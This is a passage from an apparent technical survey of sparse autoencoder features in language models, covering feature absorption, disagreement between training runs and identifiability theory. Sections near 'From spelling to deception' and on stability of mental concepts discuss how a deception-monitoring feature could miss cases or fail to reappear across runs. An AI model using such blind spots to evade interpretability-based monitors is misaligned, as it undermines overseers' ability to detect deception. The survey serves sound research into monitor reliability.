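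Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to give. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe for each letter on the model's activations at the new word, using 80% of the tokens, and tested it on the rest. For each probe, they then looked for the SAE feature with the most similar encoder direction. Usually one or two features were clearly more similar to the probe than the others, but no SAE matched the probes' F1 score.

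In one dictionary of about 16,000 features, feature 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although a probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead.

Feature 1085's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But its value on "short" was about five times the main feature's typical value, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

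To find out whether the model used this component, Chanin and colleagues set each feature to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing feature 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while every other feature's effect was well below 0.5. When they first removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, zeroing the rest of it had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" information in a feature that a person would label "short".

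### Counting absorbed cases

A missed case does not by itself establish absorption, because the model may not have encoded the property on that token, or the SAE may have failed to reconstruct it. In a TopK SAE, a feature can also be inactive because $k$ others have larger values. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this *rank interference*.

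Chanin and colleagues' *absorption rate* is designed to exclude such explanations. They calculate it for each letter as follows:

1. Find the main features for the letter with a k-sparse probe, including more than one if the letter has split.
2. Collect the tokens that the full probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample.
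3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much the model's answer depends on each active feature, using a faster approximation to deleting the features one by one.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the most important feature has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classified correctly.

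Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but report that the results don't depend much on the exact values. For instance, any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 should work about as well.

The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where the main feature fires weakly or where several features share the absorbed direction. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it answers, so deleting features at the original word has little effect.

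*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, adapted the measure to work at every layer and to include partial and shared absorption. One way to do this, which Chanin and colleagues had also described, is to replace the deletion step with a calculation of how much of the probe's direction each feature supplies. The calculation covers more cases but, unlike deletion, doesn't show that the model uses the absorbed information.

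### Tuning the dictionary does not remove it

Chanin and colleagues tested the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and SAEs they had trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They found absorption in every SAE. In Gemma Scope, it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The rate varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

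Chanin and colleagues conclude that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity, for example by making it smaller and raising its L0, is not enough to solve the problem. They found that first-letter features had high recall and low precision in dictionaries with a high L0, and low recall and high precision in those with a low L0. Raising L0 therefore replaced many of the missed cases with false alarms.

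More recent measurements support that conclusion but complicate the trends. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) trained dictionaries on GPT-2 Small and measured absorption for first letters and for ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. For the families, they used words in ordinary text.

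They report two figures. *Mean absorption* measures how much other features contribute when the main features don't fully represent the concept. *Full absorption* measures how often all the main features fall below a threshold while another feature supplies a substantial part of the concept. The two follow different rules, so full absorption can be the higher one. These are the averages over three seeds for dictionaries of 24,576 features:

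| Measure | Design | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letters, mean | TopK | 11.6% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| First letters, mean | BatchTopK | 9.1% | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| First letters, full | TopK | 22.0% | 22.8% | 17.8% |
| First letters, full | BatchTopK | 14.8% | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Concept families, mean | TopK | 49.2% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Concept families, mean | BatchTopK | 48.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
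| Concept families, full | TopK | 27.1% | 25.0% | 20.6% |
| Concept families, full | BatchTopK | 30.0% | 29.6% | 27.2% |

In GPT-2, mean absorption rises with L0, the opposite of the trend in Gemma Scope, possibly because more features are active on each token at higher L0 and the mean counts their small contributions. This can't be the whole explanation, because full absorption of first letters also rises for BatchTopK. The two studies used different models, SAE designs and measures, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. Dictionary size had no consistent effect in GPT-2 either. With BatchTopK and an L0 of 120, increasing the dictionary from 12,288 to 49,152 features reduced mean absorption of first letters from 31.7% to 14.5% but raised it for the concept families from 52.2% to 65.1%.

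Across the three dictionary sizes and three L0 values, mean absorption in the GPT-2 SAEs with TopK or BatchTopK was never below 9% for first letters or 38% for the concept families. Dalili and Mahdavi also found absorption in a published ReLU SAE for the larger Mistral-7B, measuring 66% mean and 17% full absorption for first letters. Changes to the training method can reduce absorption more than tuning dictionary size and L0 does.

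### Exceptions that the concept does not predict

Someone who knows the concept can often guess how a feature will split, such as "starts with L" into uppercase and lowercase, or "mathematics" into algebra and geometry. But nothing about the letter S suggests that a feature for words starting with S will fail to fire on "short". Karvonen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature that fires on 95% of words starting with S and fails on an arbitrary 5%.

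The exceptions occur because the dictionary happens to contain a narrower feature for those cases. For example, a "lion" feature could fire in place of a "starts with L" feature, an "animal" feature, or both. Which narrow features exist depends on the dictionary's size and training text, so the exceptions may change when someone trains a new dictionary. A person who knows only a feature's label can't work out its exceptions.

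The usual way of writing and scoring labels is also unlikely to reveal absorbed cases. The labelling model is given passages where the feature fires, which exclude these cases. Scoring does use passages where the feature is silent, but few of them will contain an absorbed case. In the dog example, the feature is silent on 92% of tokens, and only about one in 46 of those refers to a dog. If a test used 100 tokens on which the feature fires and 100 on which it doesn't, about two of the silent ones would be dogs. A scorer that applied the label "animals" perfectly would therefore get 99% of the tokens right, even though the feature misses 20% of animals.

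Absorption can also make interventions unreliable. When Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by turning off the feature for the correct letter and turning on another, the answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption is one plausible explanation, because turning off the correct letter's feature does nothing on a token where it was already inactive.

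### Searching without the right answers

For most concepts, no one has a complete list of the cases on which a feature should fire. When some labelled examples exist, Zhang and colleagues treat the concept as a set of examples and the feature as the set of inputs on which it fires. The missed cases are the concept's examples that are not in the feature's set. This comparison needs no probe, but on its own it can't show whether the model encoded the concept in the missed cases, or which other feature represented it instead.

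A search for absorption without labels has to rely on the traces it leaves in the dictionary. One trace is a mismatch between a feature's encoder and decoder. In the toy models, the general feature's encoder has a negative component along the narrow property, but its decoder does not. The narrow feature's decoder also has a component that its encoder lacks. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for this pattern, but they warn that it can have other causes.

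Another possible sign of absorption is a pair of features that never fire on the same token but have similar effects on later layers. "Short" and "starts with S" would be such a pair, because both give later layers the information that a word begins with S. In a trial on Gemma 2 2B, searching for such pairs did not reliably find absorption. Some of the pairs it returned seemed unrelated, and others fired together on newly written prompts. The search can also return pairs that are similar but don't involve absorption. Features for "Barack" and "Obama", for example, never fire on the same token and might have similar effects, but neither is a special case of the other.

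### From spelling to deception

Much of the detailed evidence for absorption comes from first letters, which are unusual concepts because every word has exactly one and it usually has little to do with the word's meaning. Dalili and Mahdavi's concept families are closer to the concepts people want to monitor, but researchers can still identify each family's members from a list of words.

The high figures for these families are also harder to interpret because the derivation above assumes that the general property has a single direction. Dalili and Mahdavi found that Mistral-7B arranges months and weekdays in rings, which take up at least two dimensions. Several features may be needed to cover such a ring, so some of the measured absorption could reflect a property that no single feature could represent.

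None of these studies measured absorption for deception, so any claim that a particular "deception" feature has gaps of this kind is an extrapolation unless someone has tested that feature. The extrapolation is plausible because phishing emails, for example, almost always involve deception and are common enough to get their own feature. If the model encodes deception as a single direction, a "phishing" feature could absorb that direction, and the "deception" feature would then not fire on phishing emails. But if "deception" is a mix of several properties that the model represents separately, there is no general direction to absorb.

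## How much do features differ between training runs?

Two dictionaries with the same size, sparsity and training text can still differ if they are trained with different random seeds. Researchers measure this difference by training several dictionaries that vary only in their seed and counting the features they share.

### Matching the features of two dictionaries

Feature numbers are arbitrary. Reordering a sparse autoencoder's features, together with their encoder and decoder weights, doesn't change what it computes, so feature 500 in one run needn't correspond to feature 500 in another. Researchers therefore match features between runs by the cosine similarity of their directions.

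The simplest rule is *nearest match*, which pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, even if several features end up with the same match. *One-to-one matching* gives each feature a different match, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose one run has separate features for uppercase and lowercase "L", and another run has a single "L" feature whose similarity is 0.85 to the uppercase feature and 0.75 to the lowercase one. Nearest match pairs both features with the single "L" feature, while one-to-one matching pairs only the uppercase feature with it and matches the lowercase feature to an unrelated one.

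Such cases are uncommon. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share of matched features with either rule, and Gerasimov and colleagues' two sets of matches overlapped by about 98%.

Most studies count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Two random directions are very unlikely to be this close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where they are almost always nearly perpendicular. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one dictionary before comparing it with another, and no pair of features reached 0.7.

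Matched features with a higher cosine similarity also tend to get more similar labels. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, had a language model rate how similar the labels of matched features were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

But two matched features can still have different exceptions. In the earlier example of absorption, the "animal" feature has the same decoder direction whether or not it fires on dogs, so comparing decoders would count both versions as one feature. Comparing encoders can also miss the difference. The version that misses dogs has the encoder direction $w_1 - w_2$, whose cosine similarity with $w_1$ is 0.71, just high enough to count as a match. If it also missed cats, and "cat" had its own perpendicular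 direction, the similarity would drop to 0.58 and the features would not match. Paulo and Belrose compared both encoders and decoders, while Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues compared only decoders.

### Fewer than half in common

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries of about 33,000 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They called a feature *shared* if comparing encoders and comparing decoders both matched it to the same feature in the other run, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each comparison. Only 42% of features were shared.

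They then trained seven more dictionaries, for nine in total. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, only about 1% ($0.58^8$) would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore recur often and others rarely. The share of features found in only one run fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained, and the curve that best fitted the decline levelled off above zero.

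For Meta's Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, two runs shared only 30% of them. It is hard to tell whether the larger model or the larger dictionary caused this, because in Pythia the overlap also fell as the dictionary grew. Pythia's overlap fell as $k$ increased and rose with longer training.

Many of the unmatched features are easy to interpret, although on average they get worse labels than matched ones. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest available partner in the other run, with a similarity of only 0.10, fired on single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words. Another feature, for definite articles and similar words in formal legal text, scored 0.91 and had no good match either. Paulo and Belrose picked these examples for their contrast, so they aren't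 typical, but they show that a single run can miss features a person would find sensible, and that a feature with a good label may not appear in another run.

### Why earlier studies found more agreement

These results surprised people partly because earlier studies had found much higher agreement. Leask and colleagues reported a 94% match for GPT-2 Small. According to Paulo and Belrose, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) also found that more than 90% of features were shared, using the same model.

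Paulo and Belrose suggest two explanations, that the earlier dictionaries were smaller and that they used ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK. Size is a weak explanation for the second study. Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 features, more than the 33,000 in the Pythia dictionaries, although only about 26,000 stayed in use in the ordinary ReLU dictionary they examined most closely. Design looks more important. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty when they compared designs on GPT-2, and Gerasimov and colleagues later confirmed this on one layer of the same model. With about 60 active features per token, 81% of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries appeared in nearly every run, compared with 52% for TopK.

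The ReLU features were more stable than the TopK features even when reconstruction was about equal. This comparison matters because the ReLU dictionaries tended to reconstruct the activations less well, which might have made them easier to reproduce. A ReLU dictionary with an L0 of 91 and a TopK dictionary with an L0 of 32 both explained 86% of the variance, but 76% of the ReLU features were stable, compared with 62% of the TopK features. The ReLU dictionary used almost three times as many features per token.

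Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their dictionaries for Pythia-160M, where TopK was more consistent than ReLU, with an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features. They chose each design's settings to maximize consistency, and their ReLU dictionaries contained many rarely active features, which lowered the ReLU average. So the ranking may depend on how well each design has been tuned.

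Their average similarity of 0.80 also doesn't determine what share of features match. If every pair had a similarity of 0.80, all of them would pass the 0.7 threshold. If two-thirds had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest 0.46, the average would still be 0.80, but a third of the features would have no match.

### Features that nearly always return

With only two runs, a researcher can see whether a feature came back but not how likely it was to do so. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated this *reappearance probability* by training 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and $k = 64$. They took one dictionary as the anchor and, for each of its features, counted the other runs that contained a match:

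$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, but few features were close to it. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is 0.05 or less. About 52% of features were stable and about 10% were unstable. The remaining 38% fell between these cutoffs, many of them near one or the other.

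Longer training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. With dictionaries of the same size, 22% of features were unstable in layer 4 of GPT-2 but only 3% in layer 10.

Removing random groups of stable features from the reconstruction damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more than removing random groups of unstable features did. Unstable features fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, but their rarity doesn't fully explain their small effect, because four unstable features were removed for every stable one. These results are averages over random groups of features and ordinary web text, so a particular unstable feature could still matter a great deal on the few passages where it fires.

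Gerasimov and colleagues also ran the experiment on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. The features could still get high detection scores, as in the study by Heap and colleagues mentioned earlier, but their stability across training runs fell sharply. The labels alone did not reveal this problem.

Features that are stable across training runs can still be wrong. In TopK dictionaries, a smaller $k$ gives more stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share fell from 62% to 50% as $k$ rose from 32 to 80. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that too low an L0 makes features merge, so a dictionary with too small a $k$ might merge the same properties in every run.

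### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which features would reappear in other runs. They trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on Pythia-70m, an even smaller model, using three seeds at each of three values of $k$. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of the other runs.

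After a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$. The last figure is low partly because 69% of that dictionary's features never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. Each activation in this model has only 512 dimensions, so a dictionary that uses 256 features per token is hardly sparse, and its result may be a poor guide to sensible settings.

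For each feature, Lim and colleagues calculated six simple statistics, such as how often it fires, how strongly it fires, and how much the reconstruction worsens without it. They trained a classifier on these statistics to tell stable features from unstable ones. At $k = 64$ it reached an AUROC of 0.87, meaning it ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and firing frequency alone gave 61%.

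The best single predictor of whether a feature would reappear in another run was *neighbour crowding*, the average similarity between the feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It reached 0.82. Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They had assumed that every run would have to learn the same isolated directions, while crowded regions would allow different solutions.

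The activations of a stable feature and its matched partner had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best candidate was at most 0.03. The two features were therefore responding to the same text, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. This is evidence that the matches did not arise merely because crowding makes it easier to find some feature above the threshold. The comparison did not test whether the two features also have the same effect on the model.

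The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 its AUROC was 0.41, worse than chance, but rose to 0.77 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to suit that model. So the classifier could save a user from retraining, at least for TopK dictionaries on models like these. But they left out features that returned in only one of the two other runs, which are presumably the hardest to predict.

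### Good scores without the same features

The usual quality scores poorly predict whether features will reappear in another run. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. For BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, the share of matched features was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. The share was higher for ReLU dictionaries, rising from 28% to 47%.

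Reconstruction was nearly as good as the reference's throughout. One standard measure replaces the model's activations with the reconstruction and checks how well the model still predicts text, with 1 meaning no loss. Even with 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK dictionaries averaged only 0.007 less than the reference on this measure. They were also about as good at detecting a known concept with a single feature. Hardly any of the small dictionary's features closely matched those of the large reference dictionary, but a researcher who looked only at these scores would conclude that it was an adequate substitute.

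At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK features, but the partners' directions were usually too different to count as a match. Partners can also have unrelated labels. In Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries, one feature labelled as medical words to do with cancer, diseases and research had a partner labelled as mathematical expressions, code and lists, with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6.

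This experiment varied the amount of data, so its percentages don't measure seed dependence. The runs may even have used the same seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely among at least 16,000 features unless both runs started from the same random weights. If they did, dictionaries with different seeds might agree even less. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every dictionary in the collection started from the same seed, which probably helped an earlier study match features between neighbouring layers.

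### Why no single percentage describes stability

The headline results differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Model and dictionary | Runs compared | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 33,000 features | 2 seeds | Encoder and decoder both match | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 33,000 features | 9 seeds | No match in any other run | 35% |
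| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | 2 seeds | Encoder and decoder both match | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,000 features | 3 seeds | Average decoder similarity | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,000 features, $k = 64$ | 96 seeds | Decoder match in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, 8,000 features, $k = 64$, 128, 256 | 3 seeds | Decoder match in both other runs | 64%, 56%, 3% |
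| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 50 million and 500 million tokens | Encoder and decoder both match | 29% |

The share of features reported as "stable" can vary widely depending on how stability is measured, even for one set of dictionaries. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, an average feature had a 75% chance of returning in another run, 52% of features returned in nearly every run, and 90% returned in more than a handful of runs.

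The meaning of "stable" also depends on the number of runs. A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.75 has a 56% chance of appearing in both of two other runs, so it would often count as stable for Lim and colleagues. It has only a 10% chance of appearing in all of eight other runs, and almost no chance of meeting the standard that Gerasimov and colleagues applied across 95 runs.

The effect of dictionary size on feature overlap between runs differs across models. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features in layer 7 of Pythia-160M rose from 6% to 47% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features. But in layer 4 of GPT-2, the same increase reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9%.

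The seed experiments by Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues also gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. If two laboratories each shuffled the text differently, their dictionaries might therefore agree less than the ones in these experiments.

A stability figure is useful for judging a dictionary only if it was measured on the same model and layer, with the same settings. Even then, it isn't enough for judging a single feature, because it averages features that almost always reappear in other training runs with features that almost never do.

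### Are features for mental concepts stable?

The closest evidence comes from the feature labels that Gerasimov and colleagues collected. Unstable features were often about spelling, such as words that start with "Tor". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of labels for stable ones. Stable features were more often about phrases, grammar or groups of related meanings, such as the phrase "so as to" or words that express uncertainty. The word "phrase" appeared in 32% of labels for stable features and 4% of labels for unstable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart with 88% accuracy from the labels alone.

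This is mildly encouraging for a concept like deception, which has little to do with spelling. But most of the stable labels concern how words function in a sentence, and a feature for "so as to" is very different from a feature for an intention to mislead. GPT-2 is also a weak model, and may represent deception as no more than a set of related words.

Song and colleagues found that the rarest features in their TopK dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.51 to their matched features in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most common. A feature that fires only on actual attempts to deceive would presumably be rare in web text. One that also fires on crime novels and news about fraud would be more common and, on this evidence, more likely to reappear in another run. Safety monitoring requires the narrower feature, which could therefore be the less stable of the two.

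Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues don't report separate results for deception, planning or other mental concepts. Researchers could easily measure how often a given feature reappears by retraining the dictionary with new seeds and looking for a match each time. If the feature reappeared in all of ten new runs, they could say with 95% confidence that its probability of reappearing is at least 0.74.

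The harder part would be interpreting a missing match. If a new dictionary had no match for "deception", the new run might have missed the concept entirely, or the feature might have split into narrower ones. Anyone running the test would need to read the labels of the nearest features and check which passages activate them before concluding that the concept had disappeared.

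## Why do training runs disagree?

Two runs that differ only in their seed minimise the same loss on the same data. They can learn different features only if training stops short of the best dictionary, or if several dictionaries are equally good or nearly so. There is evidence for both. Many dictionaries can be equally good, for example, when the model encodes a property in a plane or along a curve instead of a single direction, because many different sets of features can then cover it.

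### Training can get stuck

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that, as long as each feature keeps firing on the same inputs, the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the decoder weights when the encoder is fixed, and in the encoder weights when the decoder is fixed. The loss is not guaranteed to be convex when both change together, as they do in training.

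Their smallest example has two properties that never occur together and whose directions are perpendicular and of length one. The SAE has two features, only one of which can fire at a time. The best solution gives each property its own feature and has no error. But one feature could instead fire on both properties and add the vector halfway between them, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, while the other never fires. The squared error is then ½ on each property, 1 in total. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce it, and the silent feature gets no training signal from the reconstruction error. A clean feature for one property that ignored the other would also have a total error of 1, so replacing the blend with it wouldn't reduce the error.

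Tang and colleagues prove that a resting point like this exists for every grouping of the properties that an encoder can produce, provided at least one group has more than one member. Different random starts could therefore lead to different groupings. But these resting points are only *partial* minima, so changing the encoder and decoder together might still lower the loss. The proof also uses an approximate loss that counts only inputs with a single property present, whereas dozens of features are usually active on a real token.

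They also tested whether real training gets stuck, using a dictionary of 131,072 features for Llama 3.1 8B. After the first 5,000 of 30,000 steps, restarting the features that never fired gave a lower final loss than ordinary training. The ordinary run had therefore ended at a worse solution than it could have reached, but this doesn't show that runs with different seeds end at different solutions.

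*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that, in an idealised version of the optimisation problem, every local minimum is also a global one if the dictionary is wide enough. For $N$ activations, $N(N+1)/2$ features are enough to make this idealised problem convex, which is about half a million features for a thousand tokens. However, a dictionary that wide is useless as a list of concepts, because it has a separate feature for each distinct direction in the data.

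Dorrell also derives conditions that any local minimum must satisfy. For instance, a feature can't fire only when some other feature is active, which also explains why a dictionary can't have both a separate "dog" feature and an "animal" feature that fires on every dog. Real SAEs met these conditions on their own training data and failed increasingly on text that was less like it. This is only weak evidence that finished dictionaries are close to *some* local minimum, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If they are close to one, unfinished training alone doesn't explain why runs disagree.

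### What agreement would require

A training objective is identifiable if it and the data fix one solution, up to reordering the features. Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem that shows where this requirement enters. It compares a run on all the data with a run on a fixed fraction of it, chosen at random, and makes four assumptions:

- **Common objective:** both runs use the same SAE design, preprocessing and loss.
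- **Statistical consistency:** as the data grow, the loss measured on each sample approaches the loss over all activations the model could produce.
- **Optimisation consistency:** as the data grow, training approaches the lowest loss possible on its sample.
- **Feature identifiability:** all dictionaries that minimise the overall loss have the same encoder and decoder directions, up to reordering, and are clearly separated from any alternative.

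If all four hold, the two dictionaries converge. Let $\bar D_q$ and $\bar D_1$ contain the decoder directions from the partial and full runs, scaled to length one, and let $P$ reorder them. Then, in probability,

$$\min_P \lVert \bar D_q - \bar D_1 P \rVert \to 0$$

and the same is true of the encoders. The proof is short. Both losses approach the same overall loss, both runs approach its minimisers, and all the minimisers share the same features.

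The same reasoning applies to two runs that differ only in their seed. They share an objective and see the same data, so differences in sampling can't explain why they disagree. If they still disagree however much data they get, then either training isn't reaching the minimum or the minimum isn't unique.

Feature identifiability seems to be the assumption most likely to fail. Better training might bring a run closer to the lowest loss, but it can't ensure that only one dictionary reaches that loss. Tang and colleagues show that when a dictionary has more features than there are properties, their approximate loss can be zero for many different dictionaries. In a demonstration with four known properties, an SAE reached almost zero loss with directions that matched none of them.

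The data experiments by Ghosh and colleagues suggest a similar problem in practice. Their dictionaries trained on little data reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference dictionary but shared only a minority of its features. Even if one dictionary were very slightly better than all the others, a loss this flat would do little to steer training toward it.

Tang and colleagues also built a benchmark with 1,000 known directions in a space of 768 dimensions. TopK dictionaries of 16,000 features recovered 85% of the directions with a similarity above 0.95. ReLU dictionaries recovered none, and their best matches had an average similarity of 0.2, although they were more repeatable than TopK dictionaries on GPT-2. Poor tuning may explain some of this failure.

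### The same dictionary can give different codes

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use a stricter definition. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data yield almost the same decoder directions and almost the same *code* (the values of all features) for each input. Differences in feature order or sign don't count.

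The second requirement matters because two runs can share a dictionary and still encode the same input differently. Take a plane with the directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The point $(3, 1)$ can be written as either $3d_1 + d_2$ or $2d_1 + \sqrt{2}\,d_3$. Both codes use two features and reconstruct the point perfectly, so a TopK loss with $k = 2$ is the same for each. An L1 penalty is lower for the second code, because its values sum to about 3.4 instead of 4. This may be one reason ReLU features with an L1 penalty were more repeatable than TopK features on GPT-2.

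Nelson and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable for some dictionaries. For any continuous encoder paired with such a dictionary, there is another one that reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some inputs.

Their positive result gives conditions that rule the ambiguity out. The main one concerns features that the SAE actually uses. Take two inputs at random and pool the features active on either. For every combination $z$ of the pooled features, the decoder $D$ must roughly preserve its length:

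$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert D z \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

In other words, the pooled directions must be nearly perpendicular. The three directions in the plane are far from meeting this condition, because $d_1 + d_2 - \sqrt{2}\,d_3 = 0$. The features must also vary in strength and occur in varied combinations, so that no two always fire together. The reconstruction error must be small on almost every input. Any two SAEs that meet these conditions have nearly the same dictionary and codes, and the difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

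Real SAEs are unlikely to meet these conditions closely. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were only guaranteed to explain 65% of the variance, which allows for much more than a negligible error. Absorption also breaks the main condition, because it leaves the "dog" and "animal" features of the earlier example with a cosine similarity of 0.71, and any pool drawn from a cat and a dog contains both features.

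Nelson and colleagues then tried to build an SAE that comes closer. They allowed features to take negative values, added a penalty for overlapping directions, and gave the encoder five steps to refine its code. They first tested it on synthetic activations that were sparse sums of 4,096 known directions. The average similarity between matched features from different runs was 0.61 for an ordinary TopK SAE and 0.999 for the full version. The data can't have caused the TopK runs to disagree, because a better design made the runs agree on the same data.

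On Pythia-160M, the full version reconstructed the activations best but was slightly less repeatable than ordinary TopK:

| Version | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative values | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Negative values, overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| All three changes | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

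The last column shows the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. If two TopK runs each have 40 active features per token, an overlap of 0.40 means they share only about 23 of them.

Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining barrier for the full version, since its encoder is clearly expressive enough to reconstruct well. Unlike the synthetic data, however, a real model's activations may not be sparse sums of fixed directions, which would also explain the results. If so, better training could not recover the "right" directions.

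### Features on a circle

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) give examples of properties that a single direction doesn't capture. They took activations from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B for texts that varied in one respect, such as a person's age, the temperature, the day of the week or a colour. The activations formed smooth shapes, with similar values next to each other. Colours, for example, lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around the bowl. Such a shape is called a *concept manifold*, a curved or multidimensional region of activation space that encodes one graded property.

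These shapes also affect the model's output. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved an activation from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly.

For example, suppose a model encodes the time of day as a point on a circle, with midnight at the top and noon at the bottom, and all times are equally common. An SAE's feature values can't be negative, so it needs at least three directions to reach every point in the circle's plane. One run might learn features that point to midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., while another might learn the same arrangement rotated by 60 degrees, with features that point to 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m.

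Both sets of features can rebuild every time of day perfectly, and they have the same loss. But each feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other run, a cosine similarity of 0.5. With the usual cutoff of 0.7, no feature counts as having reappeared, although both sets span the same plane. If each run's rotation is random, the features pass the cutoff in about 76% of comparisons and fail in the rest, for reasons unrelated to the model.

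If the circle has eight evenly spaced features, each one is within 22.5 degrees of a match in the second set, however that set is rotated. That is a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, so all eight reappear in every run. But matched features can still fire at different times. If each feature fires for three hours, then at the largest possible shift, one that fires from 10:30 to 13:30 in one run matches one that fires from 12:00 to 15:00 in the other. The two share only half their hours, and a labelling model might reasonably label one "around noon" and the other "early afternoon".

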